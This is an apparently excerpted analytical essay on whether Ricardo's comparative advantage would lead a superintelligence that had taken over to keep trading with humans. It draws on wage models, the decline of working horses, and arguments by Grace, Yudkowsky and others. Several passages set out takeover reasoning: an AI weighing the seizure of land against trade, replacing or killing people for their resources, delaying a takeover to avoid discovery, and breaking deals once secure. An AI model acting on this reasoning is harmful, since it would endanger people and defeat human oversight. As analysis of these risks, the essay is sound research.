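The last of these is easy to test in the design and repair example. A repair takes the AI six minutes. If a human did it in exchange for one design, the least the AI could offer, the AI would save slightly less than six minutes. Spending six minutes explaining the job, checking the result and correcting mistakes would therefore eliminate the gain. Trade between very unequal parties faces this problem in general, because the faster the stronger party works, the more output it loses by stopping to supervise.

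A more serious problem is that an AI is a program, so a company that wants more of its work can run more copies. In the example, one extra copy does as many repairs as ten people. An AI that could add copies freely would never have to give up designs to get repairs, so the figure of 100 designs per repair would no longer apply. The AI would compare the cost of ten people with the cost of the chips and electricity for one copy. Humans would then have to be cheaper than the machines that could replace them, and their comparative advantage in repairs would not ensure that.

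Copying does not end scarcity, however, because copies need energy, land and metal. As long as these are limited, using them for one thing means giving up another. The AI would still have opportunity costs, but they would now be measured in the same resources that keep humans alive.

### Why both goods would be made in Portugal

Ricardo knew that his result depended on capital and labour staying in their own countries. If they could move freely, he wrote, it would be better for English capitalists and for consumers in both countries that "the wine and the cloth should both be made in Portugal". On his figures, making two lots of cloth and two lots of wine takes 390 people without trade, 360 with trade, and 340 if everything is made in Portugal. So trade is better than isolation but worse than moving all production to the more productive country.

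Ricardo wrote that if capital earned more in Yorkshire than in London, it would soon move to Yorkshire. It did not flow as readily from England to Portugal, because owners worried about the safety of wealth they could not watch over and people disliked leaving their own country for strange laws and a strange government. Ricardo said he would be sorry to see those feelings weaken. Ruffin counts 973 words in Ricardo's explanation of comparative advantage, of which 485 are about the difficulty of moving capital and labour. He thinks the assumption that capital and labour do not move easily between countries was the hard part of the discovery.

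No similar barrier would separate humans from a superintelligence that had taken over. It could take the land, metal and sunlight that people use, and it would not care about leaving them in human hands. In this respect, humans and the superintelligence would be more like Yorkshire and London than like England and Portugal.

Humans would also be in a worse position than England. When Ricardo imagines production moving to Portugal, the English workers move too and become as productive as the Portuguese. Humans could not become as productive as the AI by moving. Their land and energy could go to the AI, and they would have less to work with.

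Ruffin points out that the movement of resources between countries does not refute the law. In the 1960s Murray Kemp and Ronald Jones studied a model in which capital moves freely between countries and labour stays put, and he reports that Ricardo's basic insight survives in it completely. But in such a model, owners choose to send their capital where it earns more, and they collect the earnings. The model does not cover a party that takes the capital and pays nothing. Even when the owners are paid, the result is still subject to Ruffin's proviso that people must be able to live on what they have.

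### What the law leaves open

Even when every assumption holds, the law does not determine how the two sides divide the gain. In Ricardo's example, if a unit of cloth trades for 0.85 units of wine, England saves the labour of about two people on each unit of wine it imports, and Portugal saves the labour of 22 on each unit of cloth. If the cloth trades for 1.1 units of wine, England saves the labour of 29 people and Portugal saves that of two. Both prices are consistent with the law. John Stuart Mill later argued that the price depends on how strongly each side wants the other's goods. Morales Meoqui thinks Mill was wrong to say that Ricardo's own account left the price unexplained, since it explained prices by costs of production, including profit. But the modern version of the law gives only a range of possible prices.

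For the human and the AI, this range runs from 1 to 100 designs. If one AI is buying and billions of people are competing to sell, the price could fall close to 1, and nearly all the gain would go to the AI. If many AIs were bidding for a limited supply of human work, the price could rise towards 100. Even at a price of 100, a person would earn only a tenth of what an AI produces in an hour, and at a price of 1, a thousandth.

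The law also does not establish that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. Suppose a person needs the equivalent of five designs for every hour worked to pay for food, and the price of a repair is three designs. Repairing pays three times as well as designing, as the law predicts, but the person still starves. The law guarantees only that each party does at least as well as it would have done alone. That is worth almost nothing to people who have lost their land, but it is valuable to people who can feed themselves from their own farmland, because they can turn down any offer that would leave them hungry.

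The law compares trade only with no trade, which is its most important omission for the question of survival. A superintelligence that had taken over could also seize what people have, and Ricardo's calculation doesn't show that it would gain more by trading. To study that choice, economists need a different model, such as Thompson's, in which the AI decides whether to trade or steal. Step 3 of the argument is therefore plausible if "gain" means doing better than by ignoring humans. Step 4 also requires trade to be better for the AI than any other use of humans and their resources.

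### Using the law for AI

*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) applies the law to artificial agents. It notes that a less effective agent could still help a more effective one by specialising in what it does best, even if the other agent does those things better. This is a correct use of the law, but an agent can be of some help without being worth keeping alive.

Econlib, an economics website, published a fuller defence in May 2026. The essay begins with a master weaver in nineteenth-century Lancashire who is better than his apprentice at every task. He still leaves winding bobbins to the apprentice, because every hour he spent winding would be an hour away from the loom. The essay compares AI to the master. AI may read chest X-rays better than a radiologist, but the computing power it would use to talk to a patient or weigh up a treatment could read thousands of scans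 instead, so the radiologist keeps those parts of the job. The essay concludes that "the physical and economic scarcity of compute forces" machines "to specialise".

This use of the law depends on the stronger party being unable to copy itself cheaply, and the essay defends that assumption. Running a system as capable as GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model, became 280 times cheaper in about two years, but the essay argues that chips are approaching a physical limit. Their transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart, and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres wide, so the essay concludes that density can improve 140-fold. That seems too low, because 140 is a ratio of lengths, and shrinking transistors that much in both directions would fit about 20,000 times as many on a flat chip. A limit on density also would not restrict how many chips an AI can build.

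The essay's better argument is that computing always needs land, capital and electricity, and that demand for it grows faster than its cost falls. This could well keep computing scarce for a long time. The essay also grants that comparative advantage "says nothing about how the benefits are distributed", and that the floor under human wages drops as computing gets cheaper.

Its other assumptions are easy to miss because they hold in the economy it describes. The apprentice has enough to eat, and the master cannot take his home. Radiologists own their houses and can call the police, and the AI is a tool that hospitals pay for. The argument is a reasonable account of how people might work alongside such tools. Extending it to a superintelligence after a takeover would mean assuming that people kept their land and food even though nobody could make the AI respect their claim to them. The harder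 it was for the AI to get more electricity and land, the more it would gain from human help, but the more it would also gain from taking the electricity and land that humans were using.

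## Whether human work would pay enough to live on

If a superintelligence paid for everything it took, people would keep their homes, farms and savings, and the AI would have to outbid them for any land, electricity or labour it wanted. Comparative advantage would then probably leave people with something to sell. Whether they could live on what they earned would depend on the cost of having an AI do the same work, and on the price of food and shelter in an economy full of AIs.

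### Limited computing power

The economics writer Noah Smith made the best-known case for optimism in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepted that AI might become better than people at every task, but argued that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like today's. His reason was that AI needs computing power, which is limited at any given time, while human brains and muscles use none.

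In Smith's example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same time. The AI is five times as productive as the human at medicine, but it produces more value as an engineer, so the human works as the doctor.

Many readers objected that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that a richer society would find more uses for AI, so the value of its best use would keep rising. But what people can charge depends on the least valuable job still worth running an AI for, and as computing power grows, AIs become worth running for less valuable jobs. Once the $2,000 engineering jobs were filled, spare AIs would work in the clinics. A human doctor could then charge only a fifth of the price of an AI doctor, and that price would fall as computing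 power grew.

Computing power limits only AI, but people and AIs both need energy. Smith concedes that if energy were all it took to make more computing power, the owners of AIs might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. Markets have had similar effects before. Farms take most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leave households short, and cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

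He thinks chip factories are a more likely bottleneck than energy, since the cost of building one has doubled about every four years. Still, when he reposted the essay in 2026, he said the main economic danger was data centres using up land and energy that people need, and called for laws to limit them. His argument about wages therefore holds only while something other than land and energy keeps AIs scarce.

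### When a wage is too low

Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. The blogger Charles Dillon points out in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* that about a billion people in Africa today cannot afford a healthy diet, although each of them has a comparative advantage in something.

A person cannot work for long on wages too low to buy the food that supplies the body's 100 watts. If an AI could do the same work on 10 watts, its owner could profitably offer the work at a price on which a person would starve. Starting another copy of an AI might also take only 20 minutes, while raising and training a human worker takes about 20 years.

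### The land that feeds one person

A rough calculation shows how AIs and people could end up competing for the same field. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland for eight billion people, which is 0.2 hectares each, or a square about 45 metres on a side. Averaged over day and night, all seasons and all weather, about 180 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of ground. Solar panels turn about a fifth of the light that hits them into electricity. They cover only about a third of a solar farm, because the rows need gaps between them, and the equipment loses some of the power. That leaves about 10 watts per square metre of land:

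$$2{,}000\ \text{m}^2 \times 10\ \text{W/m}^2 = 20{,}000\ \text{W}$$

The land that feeds one person could yield 20 kilowatts of electricity, about 200 times the power the person's body uses. Someone who ate only grain would need only about 650 square metres at average world yields, but even that plot could yield about 65 times what the body uses. The gap is so wide because crops capture energy poorly, and on the larger plot only about 0.03 per cent of the sunlight ends up in the person's food.

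Whether an AI would outbid the person depends on how much work it could do with the electricity. Let $n$ be the number of AI workers the plot could power, each doing as much as one person. Let $k$ be the yearly cost of one AI worker's hardware, including its chips, its solar panels and any robot body, and let $R$ be the yearly rent of the plot. Each AI worker then costs $k + R/n$ a year, and no employer has a financial reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. The person has to earn at least $R$ to eat, so they can live on their wage only if

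$$k + \frac{R}{n} \ge R$$

If an AI worker uses one kilowatt, then $n$ is 20, and the person can afford the plot only while its rent is no more than about 1.05 times the cost of one AI worker's hardware. With some invented prices:

| Hardware per AI worker | Rent of the plot | Highest wage | Wage minus rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $100 | $20,005 | $19,905 |
| $1,000 | $100 | $1,005 | $905 |
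| $1,000 | $5,000 | $1,250 | −$3,750 |

In the last row, the owner of the AIs can easily pay $5,000 for the plot, which is only $250 for each of 20 AI workers, while a person has to pay the whole rent out of one wage. Smith is in effect predicting that hardware will stay expensive compared with land. The danger comes if hardware gets cheap and AIs multiply until land is scarce.

If an AI needed more than 20 kilowatts to match what the person does in their best job, the person could outbid it at any rent, because the plot could not power even one such AI. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. AI chips of the mid-2020s perform very roughly two trillion operations per joule, so matching a brain would take between 5 and 500 kilowatts. Chips 25 times as efficient would lower the top of that range to 20 kilowatts.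 Many jobs also take an AI far fewer operations than these estimates suggest, so people could lose this advantage.

AIs could start with deserts, however, which get more sun than farmland and grow little food. While empty desert remained, nobody would need to pay much for a wheat field to get solar power. But the empty desert might not last long in a fast-growing economy. If solar farms covered 1 per cent of the world's land and their area doubled every two years, they would cover all of it in about 13 years.

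### Models of an economy in which AI can do all work

Economists have modeled what would happen to wages under artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every job a person can. Their answers differ mostly because they assume different things about land, technology and what people want to buy.

Matthew Barnett's analysis, published by the research group Epoch AI, gives land a central place. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula in which output $Y$ depends on technology $A$, labour $L$, capital $K$ such as machines and buildings, and land $W$:

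$$Y = A L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

The wage equals the extra output from one more worker, and AIs count as workers. If labour and capital both grow $m$-fold while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by $m^{-c}$. If $c$ were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both would halve the wage.

Better technology could make up for this, and in that example it would only have to double productivity. Barnett thinks technology might well raise wages for many years, but he doubts that it can improve forever. Growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AIs would lower wages.

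In an economy with only human workers, wages that fall below subsistence eventually recover, because people die and labour becomes scarce. AIs would prevent this recovery, because they could go on multiplying at wages too low to feed a person. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These figures are his guesses and are not derived from the formula. In the nearer term, he sees the risk that AIs multiply faster than factories, roads and railways, leaving each worker with less to work with.

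Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more optimistic about wages. He assumes that AI can do any job given enough computing power, that computing power grows without limit, that markets are competitive, and that doubling every input doubles output. In the long run, a worker whose job AIs also do earns

$$\text{wage} = A \times \text{CEU}$$

where CEU is the computing power needed to replace the worker in the task that is hardest to automate, and $A$ is now the value of a unit of computing power. People are therefore paid for the computing they save. This is the best price that comparative advantage allows them, because the AI economy is so large that its own costs set prices. AIs may leave some less essential work to people, but that work pays even less, since AIs would take it over if it paid more.

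In Restrepo's basic model, $A$ settles at a fixed value however much computing power there is, so wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing. Smith expected the value of AI's time to rise without limit. More computing power alone would not cause this, but it could happen if AI scientists kept improving technology, which Restrepo considers in an extension of the model.

Labour's share of income would fall almost to zero. Restrepo quotes an estimate that the world could eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Even at the highest estimate of the brain's computing power, eight billion people would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of that.

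A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a good income, and Restrepo proves that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. If a small cross-section of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn what they used to earn. But competitive markets already arrange production to get the most output, so moving these workers cannot increase total output. They must therefore have been producing at least as much outside the zone. This result applies only to workers as a group, and individual workers could still lose a great deal.

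The proof also assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. If land and energy are scarce too, the workers in the zone have to bid against AIs for them, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument then fails. He expects AI to help expand the supply of both, and adds that even if it didn't, wages and land rents together would still rise. His results are therefore compatible with Barnett's, since total income from work and land can rise while people who own no land become unable to afford food.

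Other economists ask what people would buy. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell writes that labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model once automation is advanced enough. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, replies that people might keep paying for things made or done by humans. If 15 per cent of all spending went on such things, and 30 per cent of that reached human workers, labour would get at least 4.5 per cent of all income. If labour's share today is about 60 per cent, the economy would have to grow about 13-fold to keep total wages at today's level. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, also find that wages can rise while labour's share falls.

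Albrecht's 15 per cent is an assumption, though he has some evidence that people value human work for its own sake. In one set of experiments, buyers valued a human-made artwork 44 per cent more if others could not have it, but an AI-made one only 21 per cent more. Trammell's counterexample is Coca-Cola, whose share of the American soda market has fallen from half to less than a fifth because of competition from so many new drinks. AIs could invent new products far faster than drinks companies do.

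Forecasts for the next few years help less, because they stop well short of full automation. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the period to 2030, when AI does a growing share of office and other mental work and displaced workers look for jobs elsewhere.

### What happened to working horses

There is a well-known precedent for workers whose upkeep came to cost more than their work was worth. The economist Wassily Leontief used the decline of the horse as a warning to human workers as early as 1966. USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products*, part of the 1959 farm census, gives the number of horses and mules on American farms:

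| Year | Millions |
|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 |
| 1880 | 12.2 |
| 1900 | 21.6 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1959 | 3.0 |

The number of horses and mules fell by 88 per cent in 39 years. According to *Less Horses*, a news item from 1944, horses had peaked at 21.4 million in 1915 and mules at 5.9 million in 1925.

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines created more work for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how a new railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because horses were needed to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations. Steam engines took over only one of the horse's jobs, but petrol engines eventually took over nearly all of them.

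The essay uses an example to explain why comparative advantage did not save the horse. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul five ton-miles of freight, meaning one ton for five miles or the equivalent. A tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing, since each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul ten more ton-miles. But if that extra hauling earns less than the price of the horse's feed for the day, the farmer does better without the horse.

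Feed got cheaper as horses disappeared, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. This did not save the horses, probably because they also needed stables and the farmer's time, which did not get cheaper in the same way. Similarly, AI could make many goods cheaper and still leave people unable to live on a wage if land or housing became more expensive.

Csorba (1959) reports in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* that about 85 per cent of the animals remaining in 1956 did at least one day of farm work that year, mostly light jobs such as planting and cultivating. The other 15 per cent were riding horses or did nothing. Two-thirds of the farms that worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days in the year. Many of the working animals were on small southern farms, where cotton and tobacco growers could not afford a tractor. The jobs that horses still have, such as racing and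 giving pony rides, mostly require a horse.

### How far people resemble horses

In *What about the horses*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argues that people are unlikely to be displaced by AI as horses were by engines. He says engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything, perhaps 100 times, so horses had almost no comparative advantage. AI's lead over people is likely to be uneven. An AI might do the work of 1,000 programmers but of only two economists, which would leave people room to specialise.

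This account of horses is doubtful, because horses did have comparative advantages and still lost their jobs. A horse could find its own way along a road, feed itself from a field, heal from minor injuries and produce more horses, and no tractor could do any of that. Tabarrok himself concedes that the goods people make could become so plentiful that their prices fall faster than people's output rises.

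His better argument is that people, unlike horses, can use tools. Farmers still earn a living although food is cheap, because a tractor lets each of them grow far more of it. If AI led to better tools for people as well as better robots, human pay could keep rising.

But investors would have to choose whether to buy tools for people or robots that work without them. In the discussion below *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, its author sketches a model of this choice, with two ways to produce the same goods:

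$$Y = A_h L^{\alpha} K_h^{1-\alpha} + A_r K_r$$

People working with capital $K_h$ produce the first part, and robots worth $K_r$ produce the second. Investors move money to whichever earns more, so as robots improve they put less into equipment for people. The wage is then proportional to

$$A_h \left(\frac{A_h}{A_r}\right)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

With the usual value of two-thirds for $\alpha$, wages fall unless technology for human workers improves at least a third as fast as robots do. If robots improved by 10 per cent a year and technology for human workers by 2 per cent, wages would fall by about 2 per cent a year. So wages can fall even if land does not run short.

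People can also retrain, but that helps only while there are jobs that AIs cannot do more cheaply. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) discusses a model in which AI takes over routine work and people move on to problems at the frontier of knowledge. A superintelligence would be better than people at those problems too.

Another difference is that breeders could respond to falling demand for horses by producing fewer foals. In 1940 inspected plants slaughtered only 6 per cent as many horses and mules as disappeared from farms. By 1956 the figure was 49 per cent, according to Csorba, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. Nobody adjusts the human population to suit employers, so a collapse in wages would hit people already alive. Having fewer children would not do much to raise wages either. In the past a shortage of workers pushed pay up, but AIs could fill any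 gap.

### Income from owning things

The most important difference is that people own land, houses, companies and, so far, the AIs, whereas horses owned nothing. Barnett stresses that his forecast is about wages, not welfare, since people could live on dividends, state benefits or charity. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people received 1 per cent of its income, they would have ten times as much as the whole economy produces today.

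Many people own very little, however, so most of this income could go to a few people. Restrepo suggests sharing it through a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns. Dillon considers similar schemes, but warns that rich countries might help only their own citizens.

What people own also matters. Someone who owned 0.2 hectares would be safe from rising rents, because they could always grow food on it instead of renting it out to an AI. Someone who owned only chips might do badly if computing became cheap and land expensive, as in the last row of the table of rents.

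The case that human work would pay enough to live on is weaker if AIs own the resources they use. Smith assumes that the profits from AI go to people, and he lists the possibility of AI ownership as a separate worry. A superintelligence that had taken over but still respected existing property would keep the income from everything it built afterwards. An indifferent AI would also not want live music or handmade furniture, so the demand for human work that Albrecht and Tabarrok rely on would shrink to what people could buy from one another.

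People with enough farmland could still feed themselves and hire others. But at the higher rent in the example, a landowner would give up $5,000 a year in rent for every person fed from that land, and people without land could not earn enough from the AI to cover that rent.

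## Ants, and what makes a weaker party worth trading with

AIs would pay people for work and land only if they bothered to deal with people at all. Doubters often say that "we don't trade with ants". Ants are so much weaker than humans that nobody bargains with them. People step over them, or poison them when they get into the kitchen, and a superintelligence might treat people much the same way.

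Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that the saying gives the wrong reason. She thinks people would trade with ants if they could, because ants could do a lot of valuable work.

### What ants could do for people

Ants can reach places that people can't, so they could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack, or check for smoke inside a wall. Farmers have used them against crop pests since about 400 AD. People could get almost none of this work by force, since all they could take from a colony is its soil and the crumbs it has collected. Grace thinks the saying that we don't trade with ants treats trade as a swap of things that already exist, when much of the gain comes from what each side can do for the other.

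Grace estimates what ant labour would cost. An ant eats about two milligrams a day, so a million ants need two kilograms of food, about $3 worth of sugar. She raises the pay to $5 because the ants would have to earn more than they get by foraging. If a colony of meat ants takes three weeks to strip the carcass of a 1.5 kg bandicoot, it moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day. A colony could therefore keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour.

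The comparison is closer than it looks, because five dollars buys nearly nine minutes of the cleaner's time and sweeping a small floor may not take much longer. But Grace picked sweeping as a job where ants have little advantage over people, and she expects ants to do far better in pipes or on skyscrapers.

On her account, the main obstacle is communication. People can't tell ants what to do or get across that payment depends on doing it, and an ant may not remember a promise it made five minutes ago. Some deals would need only a tiny vocabulary. If people could tell a colony that it would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain. Barnett makes a similar point about mosquitoes. People would happily supply them with stored blood in return for never being bitten, if mosquitoes could make agreements.

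Grace concludes that the analogy with ants fails because AIs can talk to people. She considers the objection that a superintelligence's ideas might be as far beyond people as human ideas are beyond ants. She answers that useful deals need few shared ideas, and an offer such as "go over there and we won't kill you" needs hardly any. Monkeys in Bali trade without language when they steal tourists' belongings and return them for food.

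Her diagnosis may overestimate the ants. Most of the jobs on her list require a worker to grasp a goal and adjust to surprises, so a colony that could hear instructions might still be unable to follow them. People might likewise be unable to follow a superintelligence's instructions for its most difficult work. They could still do simpler work, just as dogs can learn useful jobs without understanding what the jobs are for.

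### Four conditions for trade

Yudkowsky replied to Grace that trade with ant colonies would work if, and only if, four things were true:

1. People could communicate with the colonies cheaply.
2. The colonies kept their bargains.
3. There was some useful kind of task that the colonies would do reliably.
4. People could not make a technology that did the task with fewer resources. Ants engineered to eat less and accept a smaller share of the gains would count as such a technology.

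Humans and a superintelligence could communicate easily. Human speech is slow for a computer, but the AI could leave the talking to a small copy of itself.

It is less clear that people would keep their bargains. Most people honour contracts, but after a takeover many would find the AI's terms insulting and some would try to sabotage it. Even 1 per cent would be 80 million people. The AI could deal with this by choosing whom to hire and watching them closely. Yudkowsky's list also leaves out whether the stronger party keeps its word. An ant colony that left a house in return for honey could not make anyone put out more the next day.

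Humans currently meet the condition about useful work. They have long done nearly everything an economy needs, and the AIs of 2026 depend on them to mine metals, make chips and keep power stations running.

The main dispute is over cheaper technology. Even the cafeteria might not hire ants that could talk, because a $400 robot vacuum cleaner that lasted three years would cost about 37 cents a day plus a little electricity, far less than $5.

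Yudkowsky believes that for anything a human can do, there is a technology that can do it with fewer resources. His example is the film *The Matrix*, in which machines use people as a source of electricity. The machines would have no reason to pay people to pedal generators instead, because that is a poor way to make power. Someone who pedalled at 75 watts for eight hours a day would average 25 watts, while solar panels on the land that feeds one person would average about 20,000 watts.

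Thinking is a harder case than pedalling. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that the brain is already very efficient for its energy budget, so a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware. One reply is that AI hardware can be made much larger than a brain. This is a good answer to doubts about how capable an AI could become, but it doesn't show that an AI would think more energy-efficiently, because doubling the same hardware also doubles the power it uses.

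A stronger reply is that nobody can employ a brain without its body. The brain uses about 20 watts, the body uses another 80, and feeding both takes a plot of land. Solar panels on that plot could power an AI to do the same work, even if it were far less efficient than the brain. So Yudkowsky's claim could be true of land even if the brain were the most efficient computer possible.

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares note that a person teamed with a chess program plays worse than the program alone, and that doctors who use AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone. They also consider whether humans would be valuable for their different perspectives, but answer that a superintelligence could design a range of AI minds that were more varied than humans and took less energy to run.

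Chess and diagnosis are weak guides to the whole economy because only a correct answer matters in them. Machines are much further from replacing people at plumbing or looking after a confused patient, though better robots could probably do that work too.

### Replacement

A better technology could do more than compete with people for work, because the AI could build it from the resources that people were using. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that a sufficiently capable AI would take a person apart once it could "rearrange your atoms into an even better trading partner". The new partner might be a drone that worked without payment. He compares people to cows, which survive partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's parts into anything more useful than a cow. He thinks the number of cows might collapse, as the number of horses did, if laboratories learn to grow meat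 cheaply.

The atoms in human bodies would give a superintelligence little reason to kill people. Everyone alive weighs about 400 million tonnes in total, roughly a fifth as much as the steel the world makes in a year. The land, water and sunlight that keep people alive would be worth far more to it.

Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states the condition more carefully in a comment. Trade stops protecting people, whatever their comparative advantage, when the AI can kill them and use their matter and energy to build something more useful to it than humanity.

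This can be put as an inequality. Let $T$ be the yearly value to the AI of one person's work, after the cost of supervising it. Let $M$ be what the AI could get each year from the best other use of the resources that keep that person alive, and let $c$ be the cost of making the change, spread over the years that follow. An AI that cares only about these gains keeps the person if

$$T \ge M - c$$

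Comparative advantage shows at most that $T$ can be greater than zero. Yudkowsky applied the same test to the whole planet in his MIRI essay on the Sun. He wrote that the law does not imply that Earth can produce more of what a superintelligence values from its $77 of sunlight than the superintelligence could produce from the same sunlight. He thought it would be rather odd if Earth could.

The inequality also applies to each person separately. An AI that needed 10,000 mechanics would have no reason to keep eight billion people, and each extra mechanic it hired would be worth less to it. Even if some human skill remained valuable for a very long time, most people could fail to satisfy the inequality.

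### How replacement differs from being outbid

People can also lose land to AIs in an ordinary market, but replacement is worse because they have no right to refuse.

Suppose a plot of farmland is worth $5,000 a year to an AI, and the plot feeds a person whose work is worth $1,250 a year to it. In a market, the plot's owner could turn down an offer of $5,000 a year. But if the AI decides how to use the plot, it doesn't matter who used to own it. The AI would gain $3,750 a year by replacing the person, so even if the change cost $10,000, it would recover the money in less than three years.

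The remedies differ too. A universal income could help people who had been outbid, but not people whose farms and homes the AI had already taken. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly concludes that comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with people who already have guarantees that protect them, but gives no extra security to people who lack such guarantees.

### How long people would stay useful

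Replacing people takes time and effort, which could protect them for a while. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* points out that most of the value of an invaded country is in its people and infrastructure, which the invader can't quickly rebuild or bring under its control. A superintelligence that took over with few robots would similarly need people to run the mines, factories and power stations until it had machines to do so.

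In a podcast interview, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says that superintelligences in this period might at first coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone, then switch to robots they control from a data centre. He expects the default outcome to be takeover and extinction, because AIs could pursue their goals better without people, but he puts the chance of a better future at roughly 25 to 30 per cent.

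The length of this period would depend mainly on how fast robots could multiply. If an AI began with ten million robots, each able to do one person's work, and doubled their number every year, it would take about eight and a half years to match the world's 3.5 billion or so workers. Doubling every three months would shorten that to about two years.

Grace thinks AI may become powerful well before people become useless to it. A system might be good enough at hacking or designing weapons to seize power, but still be bad at repairing a pump. People could then keep a range of niche jobs for some time. She concedes that people will eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us, because ants can do many things that we can't.

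An AI that planned ahead, however, could wait to take over until it no longer needed human workers, unless it feared that people would discover its plans or that a rival would move first. Human usefulness might therefore do more to delay a takeover than to protect people afterwards.

Barnett objects more generally that technology can make trade cheaper as well as killing. People who expect the stronger party to turn from trade to killing usually assume that technology will make killing cheap. Barnett thinks giving mosquitoes stored blood would cost less than eradicating them, and he asks why the cost of eradication should fall faster than the cost of the blood.

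This question works well for mosquitoes, since people only want them to stop biting. It works less well when the stronger party also wants the land the weaker party lives on. An AI that spares people then gives up whatever else it could have done with their land. As its technology improved, it could do more with each hectare, so $M$ would rise even if keeping people fed came to take very few resources. Barnett presented the mosquito case only as a reply to the idea that powerful parties never trade with weak ones, and he said that applying it to future AIs would need a longer argument.

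### Staying out of the way

Grace points out that even a creature with no skills can offer to move. If poisoning a colony costs $20 and the ants would leave for $1, the householder saves $19 by paying them. People might similarly offer to leave an area the AI wanted, or to stop resisting, in exchange for being left alive.

The AI would pay humans no more to leave than it would cost to remove them by force. It might pay nothing, because a believable threat would also make them leave. Humans would also need somewhere to go. Ants that leave a kitchen can live in the garden, but an AI that wanted all the land and sunlight on Earth would have to give up some of it to offer humans a place.

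Rough figures from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggest that the offer would be worth very little. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He also thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself from serious trouble using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If both guesses are right, a secure AI would lose more by sparing people than it would gain from their promise to cause no trouble. The promise would be worth far more during a takeover, when human resistance could still affect who won, but the AI might break the deal once the danger had passed.

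### Bees and gut microbes

Honeybees are a better test of the analogy than ants because people use them to make honey and pollinate crops. Beekeepers give the bees shelter, food and some protection from disease in return, although the bees have not agreed to the arrangement.

Beekeepers use what they know about bees to control them. Smoke makes bees fill up on honey, as if they were about to flee a fire, and a full bee is less likely to sting. Beekeepers take the honey and often replace it with cheaper syrup. They breed from the colonies they prefer and kill queens that perform badly. The bees' main alternative is to swarm and live elsewhere, which beekeepers also try to prevent.

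Whether this counts as trade depends on whether trade requires consent. For survival, it matters more that bees meet Yudkowsky's condition about cheaper technology, since no machine yet makes honey or pollinates an orchard as cheaply as a hive does. If one did, many beekeepers would have no financial reason to keep their bees. People who survived this way would have little control over their lives and would be safe only until the AI found something better.

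Gut microbes are even less able to make an agreement, but their position is more secure. They break down fibre that human enzymes can't digest and turn part of it into fatty acids that the body can use. In return they get warmth and a steady supply of food. They also produce chemical signals that affect digestion and the immune system, which is communication of a kind, though neither side intends it.

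The body gives up little to keep its microbes, because much of their food is of no use to it without them. $M$ in the inequality is therefore close to zero, so even a small benefit makes them worth keeping. Humans would be in a similar position if they could live on a superintelligence's waste. But its main waste would probably be low-temperature heat, which cannot grow crops, and it could use the sunlight and land that people need. Even useful microbes are not safe when their host has a more urgent aim, since antibiotics taken for a chest infection can kill huge numbers of them as a side effect.

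## When a stronger party takes instead of trading

A superintelligence that wanted something people had could pay for it or, after a takeover, take it. The theory of comparative advantage compares trade only with no trade, so it doesn't predict whether the AI would pay or take.

Let $V$ be the value of the resources in the AI's hands, $C$ the cost of taking them, and $G$ the gain from continuing to trade with their owners. Seizure pays when

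$$V - C > G$$

Each term covers the whole future, though an impatient AI gives less weight to later gains. $V$ depends on what the AI can do with the resources, not on what they are worth to their owners. $C$ includes what the AI would lose through fighting, damage and any punishment. $G$ is the value of what the owners would have supplied, minus what the AI would have given in exchange.

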